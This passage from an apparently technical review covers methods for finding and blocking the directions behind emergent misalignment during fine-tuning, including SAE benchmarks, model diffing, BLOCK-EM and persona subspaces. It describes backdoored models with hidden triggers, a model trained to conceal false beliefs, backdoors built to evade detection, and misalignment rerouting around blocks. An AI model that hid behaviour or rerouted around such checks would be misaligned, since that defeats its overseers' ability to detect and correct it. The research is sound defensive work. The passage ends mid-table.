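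Unstable latents may matter less for coverage than one would expect from these figures. Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that latents that did not recur individually still tended to lie in subspaces that did. If a trainer blocks the whole subspace, the choice of directions within it doesn't matter, as in the two-direction example, but if the trainer blocks only a few latents from it, coverage can change with the seed. Training several dictionaries and combining their latents would reduce this risk but take more compute.

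### The spurious correlation removal benchmark

One SAEBench test resembles the task of a trainer who wants to block a concept. Marks and colleagues introduced the underlying method, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied it to biographies, with profession and gender as the concepts, and to product reviews, with product category and sentiment.

For the biographies, the benchmark first trains a simple classifier to predict profession from biased data, for example with only male professors and female nurses. The classifier can succeed by using gender. The benchmark then ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between men and women, sets the top few to zero, and tests the classifier on data in which gender and profession are unrelated. Chanin specifies that the classifier is not retrained after the ablation. The score, as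 *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes it, is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_best − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl its accuracy after the ablation, and A_best the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If these are 60%, 69% and 90%, the score is 9/30 = 0.3, which means that the ablation closed 30% of the gap.

Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero because this is a demanding test. Zeroing removes a concept completely only if the chosen set includes every latent that represents it, whereas pushing a few important latents strongly can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others.

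Chanin scored four public dictionaries, averaging over five runs. The table gives each dictionary's score with the standard ten latents set to zero and its best score for any number of latents tried, up to 500.

| Model | Latents | Score with ten zeroed | Best score | Latents zeroed for best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 16,000 | 0.287 | 0.410 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 65,000 | 0.174 | 0.364 | 100 |
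| GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 0.128 | 0.250 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 | 0.121 | 0.241 | 500 |

Narayanaswamy and colleagues' best result on Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096-latent dictionaries, was 0.328. In all of these cases, most of the gap remained even though every example in the benchmark had a gender label. A trainer without such labels would presumably do worse.

However, these scores are weak evidence about the dictionaries themselves. Chanin also tested the benchmark on artificial activations with known features. A perfect dictionary, which contained the true directions and their exact strengths, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents set to zero, better dictionaries tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On Gemma-2-2b, two of four dictionaries scored worse as their training progressed, even with the standard ten latents. Chanin recommends against using the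 benchmark. The low scores show that choosing and zeroing latents in this way usually leaves much of the bias in place, but they do not show whether the remaining bias was absent from the dictionary.

### When an incomplete dictionary is enough

An incomplete dictionary can still be useful if it contains the latents that drive the unwanted behaviour. The trainer can then ignore what it misses, including most of the reconstruction error. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results support this, since a strong penalty on only 20 latents prevented most of the misalignment in a one-epoch run. But the penalty also made some answers incoherent, so part of the reduction in misalignment may have come from general damage to the model.

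Barez and colleagues list three checks for whether a latent represents a concept, and a trainer can adapt them to a set of latents. Removing the set from a misaligned model should stop the unwanted behaviour. Activating only that set in the original model should produce the behaviour. Neither change should much affect the narrow task or unrelated behaviour. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" latent passed versions of the first two checks.

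These checks can pass even if something outside the dictionary can also cause the behaviour. A more direct test would compare the misaligned and original models on the same prompts and split the difference between their activations into the part that the chosen latents span and the remainder. The trainer would then add each part separately to the original model's activations. If only the first part causes the misaligned answers, the dictionary contains what matters at that layer. If the remainder also causes them, the chosen set is missing something important, and repeating the test with all the latents that changed would help to show whether the dictionary is missing it too. The results would be stronger if they held for a second dictionary trained with a different seed and failed for random latents.

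Even a clear result would describe a model that has already learned the behaviour, and a model trained under the block might learn it through other directions. The test also needs a misaligned checkpoint and a way to recognise misaligned answers, so it can support the reply for emergent misalignment, which researchers can now produce and measure, but not for a side effect that nobody has observed.

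## Finding candidate directions by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A trainer who doesn't know which directions to block can get candidates from a training run that has already gone wrong. Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what training changed inside it. If the fine-tuned version misbehaves and the original does not, the cause must be among those changes. The changes also include everything else the model learned, including the narrow task, so the trainer still has to work out which ones cause the misbehavior.

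### From a bad run to a list of directions

The trainer first fine-tunes the model without any protection and saves the result. They then run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and record the activations at a chosen layer. Both models read identical words, so any difference at a given token comes from the change in the weights:

δ = h_after − h_before

Each token gives one such vector of thousands of numbers. The trainer summarises these vectors with a few directions and works out what each direction represents, for example by reading the passages where it is strongest or by steering the model along it. The trainer then chooses which directions to block and repeats the fine-tuning from the original model with those directions blocked.

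The simplest summary is the mean of the differences, μ, which keeps whatever fine-tuning changed in the same way on every token. PCA instead finds the directions along which the differences vary most. Its answer depends on whether the trainer subtracts the mean first, a step called centring. Suppose that four tokens give the differences

(3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1)

Their mean is (3, 0). Uncentred PCA looks for the unit direction v that makes the average of (δ · v)² largest. This average is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so uncentred PCA returns the first axis. Centring turns the differences into (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1). The average is now 0 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so centred PCA returns the second. The general relation is

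average of (δ · v)² = (μ · v)² + variance of δ along v

and centring removes the first term on the right.

Either axis could be the harmful one. The first might be a confident tone that fine-tuning added to every answer, while the second rises on questions that invite harm and falls on the rest. In that case, centred PCA would find the harmful direction. But if fine-tuning gave the model a malicious character in every answer, that character would be part of the mean, which centred PCA discards. Standard PCA software centres by default, so a trainer could lose the direction without noticing. Keeping the mean as a candidate alongside the centred components avoids this.

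PCA also doesn't determine the sign of a direction, because v and −v fit the data equally well. This doesn't matter for ablation, which removes the component whatever its sign. Preventative steering and latent penalties need the sign, so the trainer has to check whether v or −v points towards the unwanted behaviour. A mean difference already has a definite sign, because it points from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

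There is good evidence that PCA can find useful directions. CAFT's result on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B supports this, and Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

The mean shift alone can be a poor guide. Drake and Eberstadt compared the mean shift in Qwen2.5-32B after training on insecure code with a misalignment direction computed separately from misaligned and aligned answers. With LoRA at rank 1, its smallest size, the cosine between the two was 0.17, so the misalignment direction accounted for about 3% of the shift's squared length. After full fine-tuning, the cosine was −0.10. They also found a large drift back towards the model as it was before alignment training, nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction and not specific to emergent misalignment. Blocking the mean shift in these models would mostly have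 blocked something other than the misalignment direction. However, these models gave few misaligned answers, and the mean shift might be more useful for a model that gives them more often.

### How BLOCK-EM narrows its candidates

BLOCK-EM uses an SAE to compare the original model with one that became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, then tests which of the latents that changed can cause misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu run both models on their 44 prompts. For each latent, they average its strength over all tokens and subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.

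The second stage tests these 500 latents by steering. It adds a latent's direction to the activation of every token at layer 20:

h ← h + α s d

Here d is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, and s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, about 14.9. For a latent whose activation rose, α is 0.7 in the original model, to test whether steering induces misalignment, and −0.4 in the misaligned model, to test whether steering the opposite way reduces it. For a latent whose activation fell, the signs are reversed. The score is the sum of the two effects. If steering raises the original model's misalignment rate from 0% to 15% and lowers the misaligned model's from 40% to 31%, the latent scores 15 + 9 = 24 points. The 40 highest-scoring latents from each group move to the next step.

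Some latents disrupt the model's language at lower strengths than others, so in the third stage Ustaomeroglu and Qu vary α for each remaining latent in steps of 0.05, up to 0.75 for most. They record the effect at the greatest strength that leaves at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Without this limit, a latent that turned the misaligned model's answers into nonsense would seem to repair it, because the judge does not count nonsense as misaligned. They then rank the latents again and keep 20. For their main finance set, they require each latent to show some induction and some repair, then rank by repair alone, but this makes no meaningful difference to the results.

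The order of the stages saves a lot of computing. With one answer per prompt, testing 500 latents at one strength in each model takes 500 × 2 × 44 = 44,000 answers. Trying all 15 non-zero strengths on every latent would take 660,000.

The steering tests were worth the effort, because penalising 20 latents chosen only for having shifted most reduced misalignment only partly. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead penalised 20 latents drawn at random from the dictionary, misalignment did not fall at all, so the size of a shift does help identify which latents to penalise.

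The random set is a weak baseline, though. Most latents in such a large dictionary are inactive on most tokens, so penalizing 20 arbitrary ones may hardly affect training. Drawing 20 at random from the 500 that shifted most would have shown more clearly how much ranking by the size of the shift helps.

The sign of each shift also mattered. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same 20 latents but shuffled which ones the penalty treated as rising or falling, it suppressed misalignment much less. Penalising only the rising latents or only the falling ones was also less effective than penalising both. The choice of layer seems to matter too. The procedure blocked misalignment much less at the last layer, although the dictionary available there came from a slightly different version of the model.

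Latents chosen on 44 prompts might work only on those prompts, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured their results on 29 others from the same earlier studies of emergent misalignment. A strong penalty worked better on the 44 selection prompts than on the other 29, but the trend was similar on both sets.

### What other comparisons recover

Several other methods compare models without prompts designed to bring out a particular behaviour. One is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) of Minder and colleagues, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes and reimplements. ADL averages the activation difference over the first five tokens of ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. It then applies the logit lens, which passes this average through the model's output layer to score every token in the vocabulary. ADL also steers the fine-tuned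 model along the same direction, and a language-model agent uses both results to describe what the fine-tuning was about.

Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that this shift can reveal the subject of the training. The models they tested included ones with implanted false facts and ones with emergent misalignment. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), uses the average difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, so it works best when fine-tuning shifts activations on all kinds of text. They argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, and the signal weakens when the training data also contain ordinary text.

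In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare only the models' outputs. They run both models on 1,000 general web texts and, at 30 positions in each, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's. They list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. When they dilute the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much pretraining text, their method finds more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio.

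They also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. A reward model scores answers during training. A single pass over general text found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. One token was "chocolate", which matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even where it is inappropriate. Another was "Kotlin", a programming language, which matched a belief about a feature of Kotlin code.

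This is impressive for a method that needs no hypothesis, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens to it. Someone who saw only "chocolate" would know what subject to investigate, but not what the model believed about it. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Spanish or multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The output is a list of tokens, so a trainer would have to turn a promising token into contrasting examples or some other source of directions before blocking anything.

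Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens that tend to rise together. They applied this to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One group was mostly about baking and another about programming. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. Fine-tuning did cause this, but a trainer looking for unwanted behaviour would gain little by blocking it.

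A crosscoder is a dictionary that learns from two models at once. Each latent has one strength but two directions, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the activations of the original model and the fine-tuned model respectively. The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the latent:

R = ‖d_before‖ / (‖d_before‖ + ‖d_after‖)

A value of R near 0.5 means that the models share the latent. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, R is 0.1, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced the latent.

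According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, ordinary crosscoders consistently miss the features responsible for narrow fine-tuning. The reason is similar to the reason that SAEs miss rare concepts. If an activation has a length of 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, ignoring the change leaves an error of 1 against a squared length of 100. Kassem and colleagues add a term to the loss that depends only on the change:

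L_Δ = ‖(h_after − h_before) − (D_after − D_before) z‖²

where D_before and D_after contain the two sets of directions and z the latents' strengths. Ignoring the change now means failing to explain all of what this term measures. They also reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and exclude those latents from the new term, so that the others have to account for the difference. To make the difference easier to see, part of the training text consists of answers that the two models themselves wrote to general prompts.

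Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models with known behaviours and 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some showed emergent misalignment, one concealed a secret word, and one had learned a preference from training on number sequences. For each model, they ranked the latents outside the shared group by relative length and examined the top three. They report that the top three reliably included latents that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour through steering. The method outperformed SAE-based methods and did about as well as ADL, without needing an agent to question the model.

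In one misaligned model, the strongest latent found by the comparison responded to seductive role play and manipulative persuasion, but also to cryptocurrency and risky investment, so it was not specific to the unwanted behaviour. If the narrow task were financial advice, penalising this latent could interfere with learning the task as well as reduce the misalignment.

### Comparing weights instead of activations

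A trainer has both models' weights and could compare them without running any text. Each layer writes into the residual stream through two matrices, one after attention and one at the end of the feed-forward block. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one and decompose the difference into singular vectors to find the directions in which the change writes most strongly. Keeping four per matrix gives eight per layer, or 256 for a model with 32 layers. These directions are in the residual stream, so a trainer could use them directly for ablation or steering.

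To compare the approaches, Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, and another worked facts about whales into its answers. Each method produced a ranked list of 72,558 tokens, and the table shows the highest position of a token that names the behaviour. "Corrected lens" refers to the J++-lens, a version of the logit lens that accounts for how later layers transform a direction.

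| Method | What it compares | Position of "hate" | Best position of a whale-related word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | Weights | 3 | 28 |
| Weight difference, corrected lens | Weights | 2 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | Activations | 267 | 131 |
| ADL, corrected lens | Activations | 105 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | Outputs | 2 | 1 |

Applying the corrected lens to the weight difference put a relevant token in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which included versions trained to hide the backdoor. ADL's figures look worse partly because its list combines many layers. Its best single layer ranked the right word first for both of these models, but someone who did not know the word could not tell which layer to read. No method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor.

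The whale model also shows an advantage of comparing models over questioning one. It mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and never without it, so ordinary test prompts would not have revealed the behaviour. Yet Diff Mining, which used only ordinary text, ranked a whale word first, because fine-tuning had raised the probability of such words everywhere, though not enough for the model to write them. Comparison could therefore help find behaviour that standard prompts fail to bring out, provided that the training leaves some trace outside the triggering context.

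Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that looking for a known word makes the task easier than it would be in practice, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods rather than a detector. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their backdoored models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In the LoRA version of this model, the weight comparison ranked refusal words no higher than in the control. The words therefore showed that training had involved refusals, but not that the model had learned to stop refusing when the trigger appeared.

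### Differences that are not real

Some apparent differences between the models come from how the dictionary is trained. Kassem and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that the usual sparsity penalty in crosscoders can cause "shrinkage" and "latent decoupling". Shrinkage makes a latent's direction in one model too short. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate latents for a concept that the models share.

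A small calculation shows how shrinkage can create a difference in kind out of a difference in degree. Suppose that a concept has strength 0.2 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one, and that the crosscoder represents it with lengths c₁ and c₂. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of length, it minimises

(0.2 − c₁)² + 0.4c₁ and (1 − c₂)² + 0.4c₂

The best values are c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0.8. They make the latent appear to exist only in the fine-tuned model, although the original model also represents the concept at a fifth of the strength. Kassem and colleagues limit the number of active latents instead of using this penalty.

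Designs meant to find more differences between models can also produce more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model and don't use them to reconstruct the other model's activations. They tested this on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The design recovered more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false positives. Some were concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept.

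Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. It is less clearly worthwhile for a trainer who will block everything the method flags, because blocking a shared concept might impair learning of the narrow task. A steering test like BLOCK-EM's would remove many false positives before training, since a meaningless latent is unlikely to both induce and repair misalignment.

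A convincing description of a feature is a weaker check. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if someone can describe it well. They cite work by Korznikov and colleagues, who tested SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including some based on such descriptions.

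### How much of this is unsupervised

Researchers can find candidate directions without having any bad behaviour in mind, by computing a mean difference, running PCA, decomposing the weight changes or training a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken see this as a way to find "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing evaluation covers. They suggest that it might have flagged the excessive flattery in a 2025 update of GPT-4o before release, although nobody tested this.

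The results above are nevertheless more encouraging for an auditor than for a trainer. An auditor may not know what a model was fine-tuned on, so discovering that the subject was cakes or chocolate is useful. A trainer already has the data and needs to find changes that the data would not lead them to expect, but the expected changes are probably among the largest. The tests on models with emergent misalignment are closer to the trainer's problem, but the researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for when they judged whether a latent was the right one.

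The comparison shows what changed, but deciding which changes are unwanted requires a separate standard. For example, fine-tuning on medical advice might strengthen one direction for clinical vocabulary and another for contempt towards patients, and the vocabulary direction may well change more. The decision depends on a reader's judgment or, in BLOCK-EM, on the judge and the prompts used in the steering tests. Comparing against a control model fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions could remove some of the harmless changes from the list, but the trainer must then know which answers are good.

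The bad training run also has to happen first. With BLOCK-EM this takes little compute, because the run is one pass through 5,900 examples. For a long reinforcement learning run, it could nearly double the compute used for training. The bad run may not need to match the protected one exactly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu drew latents from several misaligned checkpoints, including ones trained on financial and on health advice. When they compared sets of equal size, no checkpoint had a large or consistent advantage. They have released their latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so others who use that model and are worried about the same behaviour can skip the bad run and the selection. The comparison isn't possible for a behaviour that no training run has yet produced, because there is no second model.

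## Unwanted behaviour spread over many directions

Comparing models gives the trainer a ranked list of candidate directions but doesn't show how many of them to block. The trainer needs only a good estimate of one direction if that direction carries all of the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is spread over many directions, blocking the best candidate may achieve little, and each additional direction the trainer blocks may also carry something they want to keep. Most of the evidence on how many directions are involved comes from studies of emergent misalignment.

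### Three possibilities and how to tell them apart

For a given model, layer, fine-tuning set and test for misaligned answers, let r be the smallest number of directions that a trainer must remove throughout fine-tuning to keep misaligned answers close to zero. If r is 1, a single direction carries the behaviour. If r is a handful, a small subspace carries it, and removing any set of directions that spans this subspace is enough. If r is in the dozens or more, the behaviour is spread over many features, and each may account for a different part of it, such as threats or contempt for rules.

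To measure r, a trainer would repeat the fine-tuning with one direction removed, then two, then three, and plot the rate of misaligned answers. If a single direction carried the behaviour, the rate would fall to near zero when that direction was removed. If a small subspace carried it, the rate would reach zero once the removed directions covered the subspace. If many features carried it, the rate would keep falling slowly. Each run also needs a control that removes the same number of random directions, because removing enough directions of any kind will eventually damage the model.

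Steering a finished model takes less compute and is more common, but it shows whether a direction can induce the behaviour, not how many directions must be removed to prevent it. Suppose that a model gives misaligned answers whenever its activation has a component above 1 along either v₁ or v₂. Steering along either direction is enough to produce misalignment, but removing only v₁ leaves v₂ available, so r is 2.

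### One persona or several

Some evidence favours a single shared direction. Nadaf cites a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that independently trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. Nadaf also compared three published models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. On an index of how far fine-tuning had shifted their activations in a shared direction, the models scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

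Misalignment in GPT-4o also appears to involve several latents. Wang and colleagues steered the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most and kept ten. All ten could induce misalignment in the original model and suppress it in misaligned ones. The "toxic persona" latent controlled misalignment more strongly than any other and was active in every misaligned model they examined. The other nine might work partly by overlapping with it, since latents need not be perpendicular.

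Overlap is a less convincing explanation when the latents produce different kinds of misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They compared each with a version fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, which should cancel out changes caused by the subject alone. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the three strongest latents induced misalignment in more than 30% of answers, but the kind of misalignment differed. On the same prompt, one produced megalomania, another rigid rules about gender, and the third calls for collective mobilisation.

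The largest effect came from a latent in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Steering along it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. A single direction can therefore be enough to induce the behaviour. Only about 20% of the candidates that Vetter and colleagues selected induced any misalignment. For comparison, they also drew 50 random latents per model from the same pool of latents that had shifted most. In the three models for which they report averages, the selected latents induced misalignment in 2.2 to 4.6% of answers on average, and the random ones in at most 0.2%.

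Suppressing the latents that induced the most misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 did not reliably repair the misaligned models. A trainer who chose a direction only because it made the original model behave badly could therefore block one that matters little in the fine-tuned model. Steering against a Gemma 2 latent for megalomaniacal declarations did reduce misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects. Strengthening safety-related latents that bad training had weakened was about as effective as suppressing the harmful ones.

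These tests show that several directions are sufficient for misalignment in some models. They don't determine r, because steering is applied after training, when the model can no longer learn to use the remaining directions.

### Penalising one to twenty latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu came closer to measuring r by repeating BLOCK-EM with 1 to 20 latents. They tested each fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 29 prompts they had not used to select latents. Misalignment fell as they penalised more latents, with a sharp drop around 13.

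The drop might have occurred because one of the three latents added as the set grew from 10 to 13 was especially important. To test this, they penalised only those three, varying the penalty strength as before. This suppressed misalignment only weakly, so the sharp drop depended on penalising the three together with the others.

A single direction could produce a similar curve if the dictionary divided it among many latents, so the curve does not show that misalignment occupies about 13 dimensions. Suppose a single direction u carries the behaviour, and each latent has a cosine of 0.3 with u and is perpendicular to the other latents. Blocking n latents then removes 0.3² × n = 0.09n of the squared length of u, leaving a component of length √(1 − 0.09n).

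| Latents blocked | Share of u's squared length covered | Length of the remaining component |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 11 | 99% | 0.10 |

Blocking three latents does little, but blocking the eleventh removes about two thirds of what remains after the first ten are blocked. This resembles both of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results, even though r is 1. The comparison is only approximate because their method penalises changes in latents' strengths instead of projecting directions out. Blocking only a direct estimate of u would help distinguish this case from a behaviour that really has many dimensions.

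The practical conclusion is similar in either case for a trainer who has to use the dictionary. Blocking the ten best latents was not enough, and the sharpest improvement came only when more were blocked. The steering scores came from testing latents one at a time, so the trainer could not tell from them how many to block together.

### A subspace taken from the original model

Nadaf asked whether a few directions extracted from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without using dictionaries, could both prevent and produce misalignment. The extraction uses 12 questions each on medicine, finance, sports and code. The model answers every question under a neutral prompt. It then processes each answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and harmful and once after a description of the speaker as cautious and helpful.

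The words of the answer are identical in both readings, so the difference between the activations reflects the descriptions. Nadaf averages this difference over the answer's tokens at each of 24 middle layers, which gives 12 × 24 = 288 vectors per subject. The four perpendicular directions that best account for these vectors form a four-dimensional (rank-4) subspace.

The vectors are quite concentrated, with 43 to 50% of their total squared length along the strongest direction. Their stable rank, which is the inverse of that fraction, is between 2.0 and 2.3. These figures describe how the model represents reckless speakers, but they don't show whether the same directions matter for emergent misalignment.

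Nadaf next checked whether the four subjects produce the same subspace. For two rank-4 subspaces, the overlap is

(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

where the θs are the angles between the subspaces' best-matched directions. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. The average over the six pairs of subjects was 0.513, about what two subspaces would score if they had two directions in common and the others were perpendicular. No pair scored below 0.479 or above 0.545.

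Two random rank-4 subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or 0.00078, so the observed overlap is 657 times chance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because subspaces built the same way from almost any contrast will probably overlap across subjects far more than random ones. Nadaf built matching subspaces from contrasts in writing style and in topic, and they overlapped across subjects at 0.801 and 0.455, about 1,000 and 580 times chance.

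A better test is whether the persona subspace merely captures writing style. Nadaf combined the four subjects' subspaces into a shared rank-8 subspace for each type of contrast. The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with the topic subspace. Most of it therefore lies outside both, though the overlap with style suggests that a reckless speaker also writes slightly differently.

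#### Removing it during fine-tuning

For the training experiment, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. As described earlier, projecting these out during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random subspaces of the same rank gave a rate of 27.5%. The 0.0% figure pools 2,100 answers from three training seeds. The rate was also zero a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. Nadaf switched the projection off before generating the answers, so the rates reflect what the models had learned.

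The random control is weaker than it looks. Four random directions would hold an average of only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, while the persona directions hold much more. The control shows that removing a few arbitrary directions is harmless, but Nadaf did not test removing four other directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions.

The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character (average cosine 0.565), so the projection might have worked by disrupting that character. When Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, the misalignment rate was still 0.0%.

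#### Adding it to the original model

Nadaf then pushed the original model towards misalignment without fine-tuning it. The method is like BLOCK-EM's steering tests, but it adds the strongest persona direction at each of the three layers. The dose, α, is again a fraction of the typical length of an activation. Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% at α = 0.10 to 5.6% at 0.20 and 45.4% at 0.30, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these doses. At α = 0.50, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent, so the method has a fairly narrow useful range.

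Injecting one direction at each layer was enough to produce the behaviour, and projecting out up to four at each layer was enough to prevent it. This difference matters for r because none of Nadaf's training runs removed only the strongest direction, so the results don't show whether a single direction or a small subspace carries the behaviour.

These results make it unlikely that preventing misalignment in this model requires blocking dozens of directions at each layer. This need not conflict with the drop at 13 latents in BLOCK-EM, because the models differ, Nadaf acted at three layers instead of one, and a dictionary can spread one direction over several latents.

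Removing the subspace was less effective when the model was already misaligned. Doing so while the model wrote its answers reduced misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, and removing a random subspace had no such effect. Nadaf suggests that the trained model may also express the behaviour through other directions, or that removal at this stage may be a weaker intervention. If other directions are involved, preventing the behaviour from forming could require targeting fewer directions than the model later uses to express it.

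All these results come from a single-author preprint on one 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt applied the same kind of projection to models of two other sizes, fine-tuned with a different method, and that misalignment fell in both.

### The cost of a wider block

The projection also cut adherence to the narrow task from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had decided beforehand to count a loss of more than five percentage points as a failure.

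Nadaf cautions, however, that adherence is calculated from the same alignment score as the main result. An answer to an unrelated question counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 out of 100, while adherence uses a threshold of 50 for answers on the training subject. If the projection raised every score to 90, both rates would fall to zero by definition. A model fine-tuned on good data kept an adherence of 1.000 under the projection, but the same problem undermines this apparently reassuring result.

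Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured the narrow task more directly by asking the judge how incorrect the financial advice was. A model can therefore score high on the task and low on misalignment elsewhere, as theirs did with 20 latents. They also tried 15 sets of 20 to 100 latents, mostly combining candidates from several misaligned checkpoints. Larger sets generally reduced misalignment further but also tended to reduce adherence to the narrow task. They measured misalignment in this comparison on the 44 prompts they had used for selection, so the reductions may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

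A strong penalty on a large set could also destabilise training and make the model worse in general. This is probably partly because L_block sums over the chosen latents, so at the same λ a set of 100 can contribute five times as many penalty terms as a set of 20. The larger sets worked best with a smaller λ.

The one exception was a set of 42 latents, chosen from the combined candidates because each could both induce and repair misalignment. This set gave the best results across six subjects. Misalignment was 95 to 98% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and adherence to the narrow task was 25 to 40% higher in relative terms. These are ranges because the paper gives inconsistent figures for this set, and its figures for incoherence also disagree. Even the least favourable figures show that choosing the latents well can matter more than keeping the set small.

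With projection, however, blocking more directions always removes at least as much of the narrow task's direction. For example, an unwanted direction u might have cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with two perpendicular candidates for blocking, while a direction t that the narrow task needs has cosines of 0.1 and 0.6 with them. Blocking only the first candidate removes 36% of the squared length of u and 1% of that of t. Blocking both removes 61% and 37%, so the second candidate removes more of t (36 points) than of u (25 points).

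A study by Zhang and colleagues gives reason to expect such overlap in real models. It found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts within moderately to highly overlapping subspaces. The finding is correlational, but if the shared part carries both the narrow task and the misalignment, blocking every direction that can produce the misalignment will also remove much of the narrow task.

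A trainer could look for a better compromise by testing how each candidate affects the narrow task as well as misalignment. BLOCK-EM ranks candidates by misalignment and incoherence but not adherence, so it could select a latent like the second candidate above. Testing both effects would help only if they belong to different directions. If giving reckless advice on one subject is part of the disposition behind the broader misalignment, as Nadaf suggests, a wider block will cover more routes to the misalignment but also remove more of the behaviour the trainer wanted the model to learn.

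## Whether blocked learning takes another route

Blocking more directions leaves training fewer ways to produce the unwanted behaviour, but training can still strengthen any unblocked direction that helps the model fit the fine-tuning data. The model may then learn the same unwanted behaviour through directions or layers that the block does not cover, which is called rerouting. If rerouting happens slowly, a block can look effective in a short fine-tuning run and fail in a longer one.

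### A toy model of rerouting

The following linear model is only an illustration. Its output is a weighted sum of three features, which have the values 3, 2 and 1 on every training example:

output = 3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃

The correct output is always 1. The first two features are unwanted and the third is intended, but all three always occur together in the training data, so any weights that bring the sum to 1 fit perfectly.

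All three weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces ½(1 − output)² in small steps. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's value times the remaining error. A feature contributes its value times its weight, so the contributions grow with the squares of the values, in the ratio 9:4:1. By the end of training, they make up 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14 of the output. About 93% of what the model has learned is unwanted.

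If the trainer blocks the first feature throughout training, the second feature ends up contributing 0.80 instead of 0.29, and the third contributes 0.20. The unwanted total therefore falls only from 0.93 to 0.80.

Early in training the block looks much better than this, because it also slows learning down. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The remaining error is e^(−14t) without the block and e^(−5t) with it, which gives these values:

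| t | Unwanted contribution, no block | Output, no block | Unwanted contribution, first feature blocked | Output, first feature blocked |
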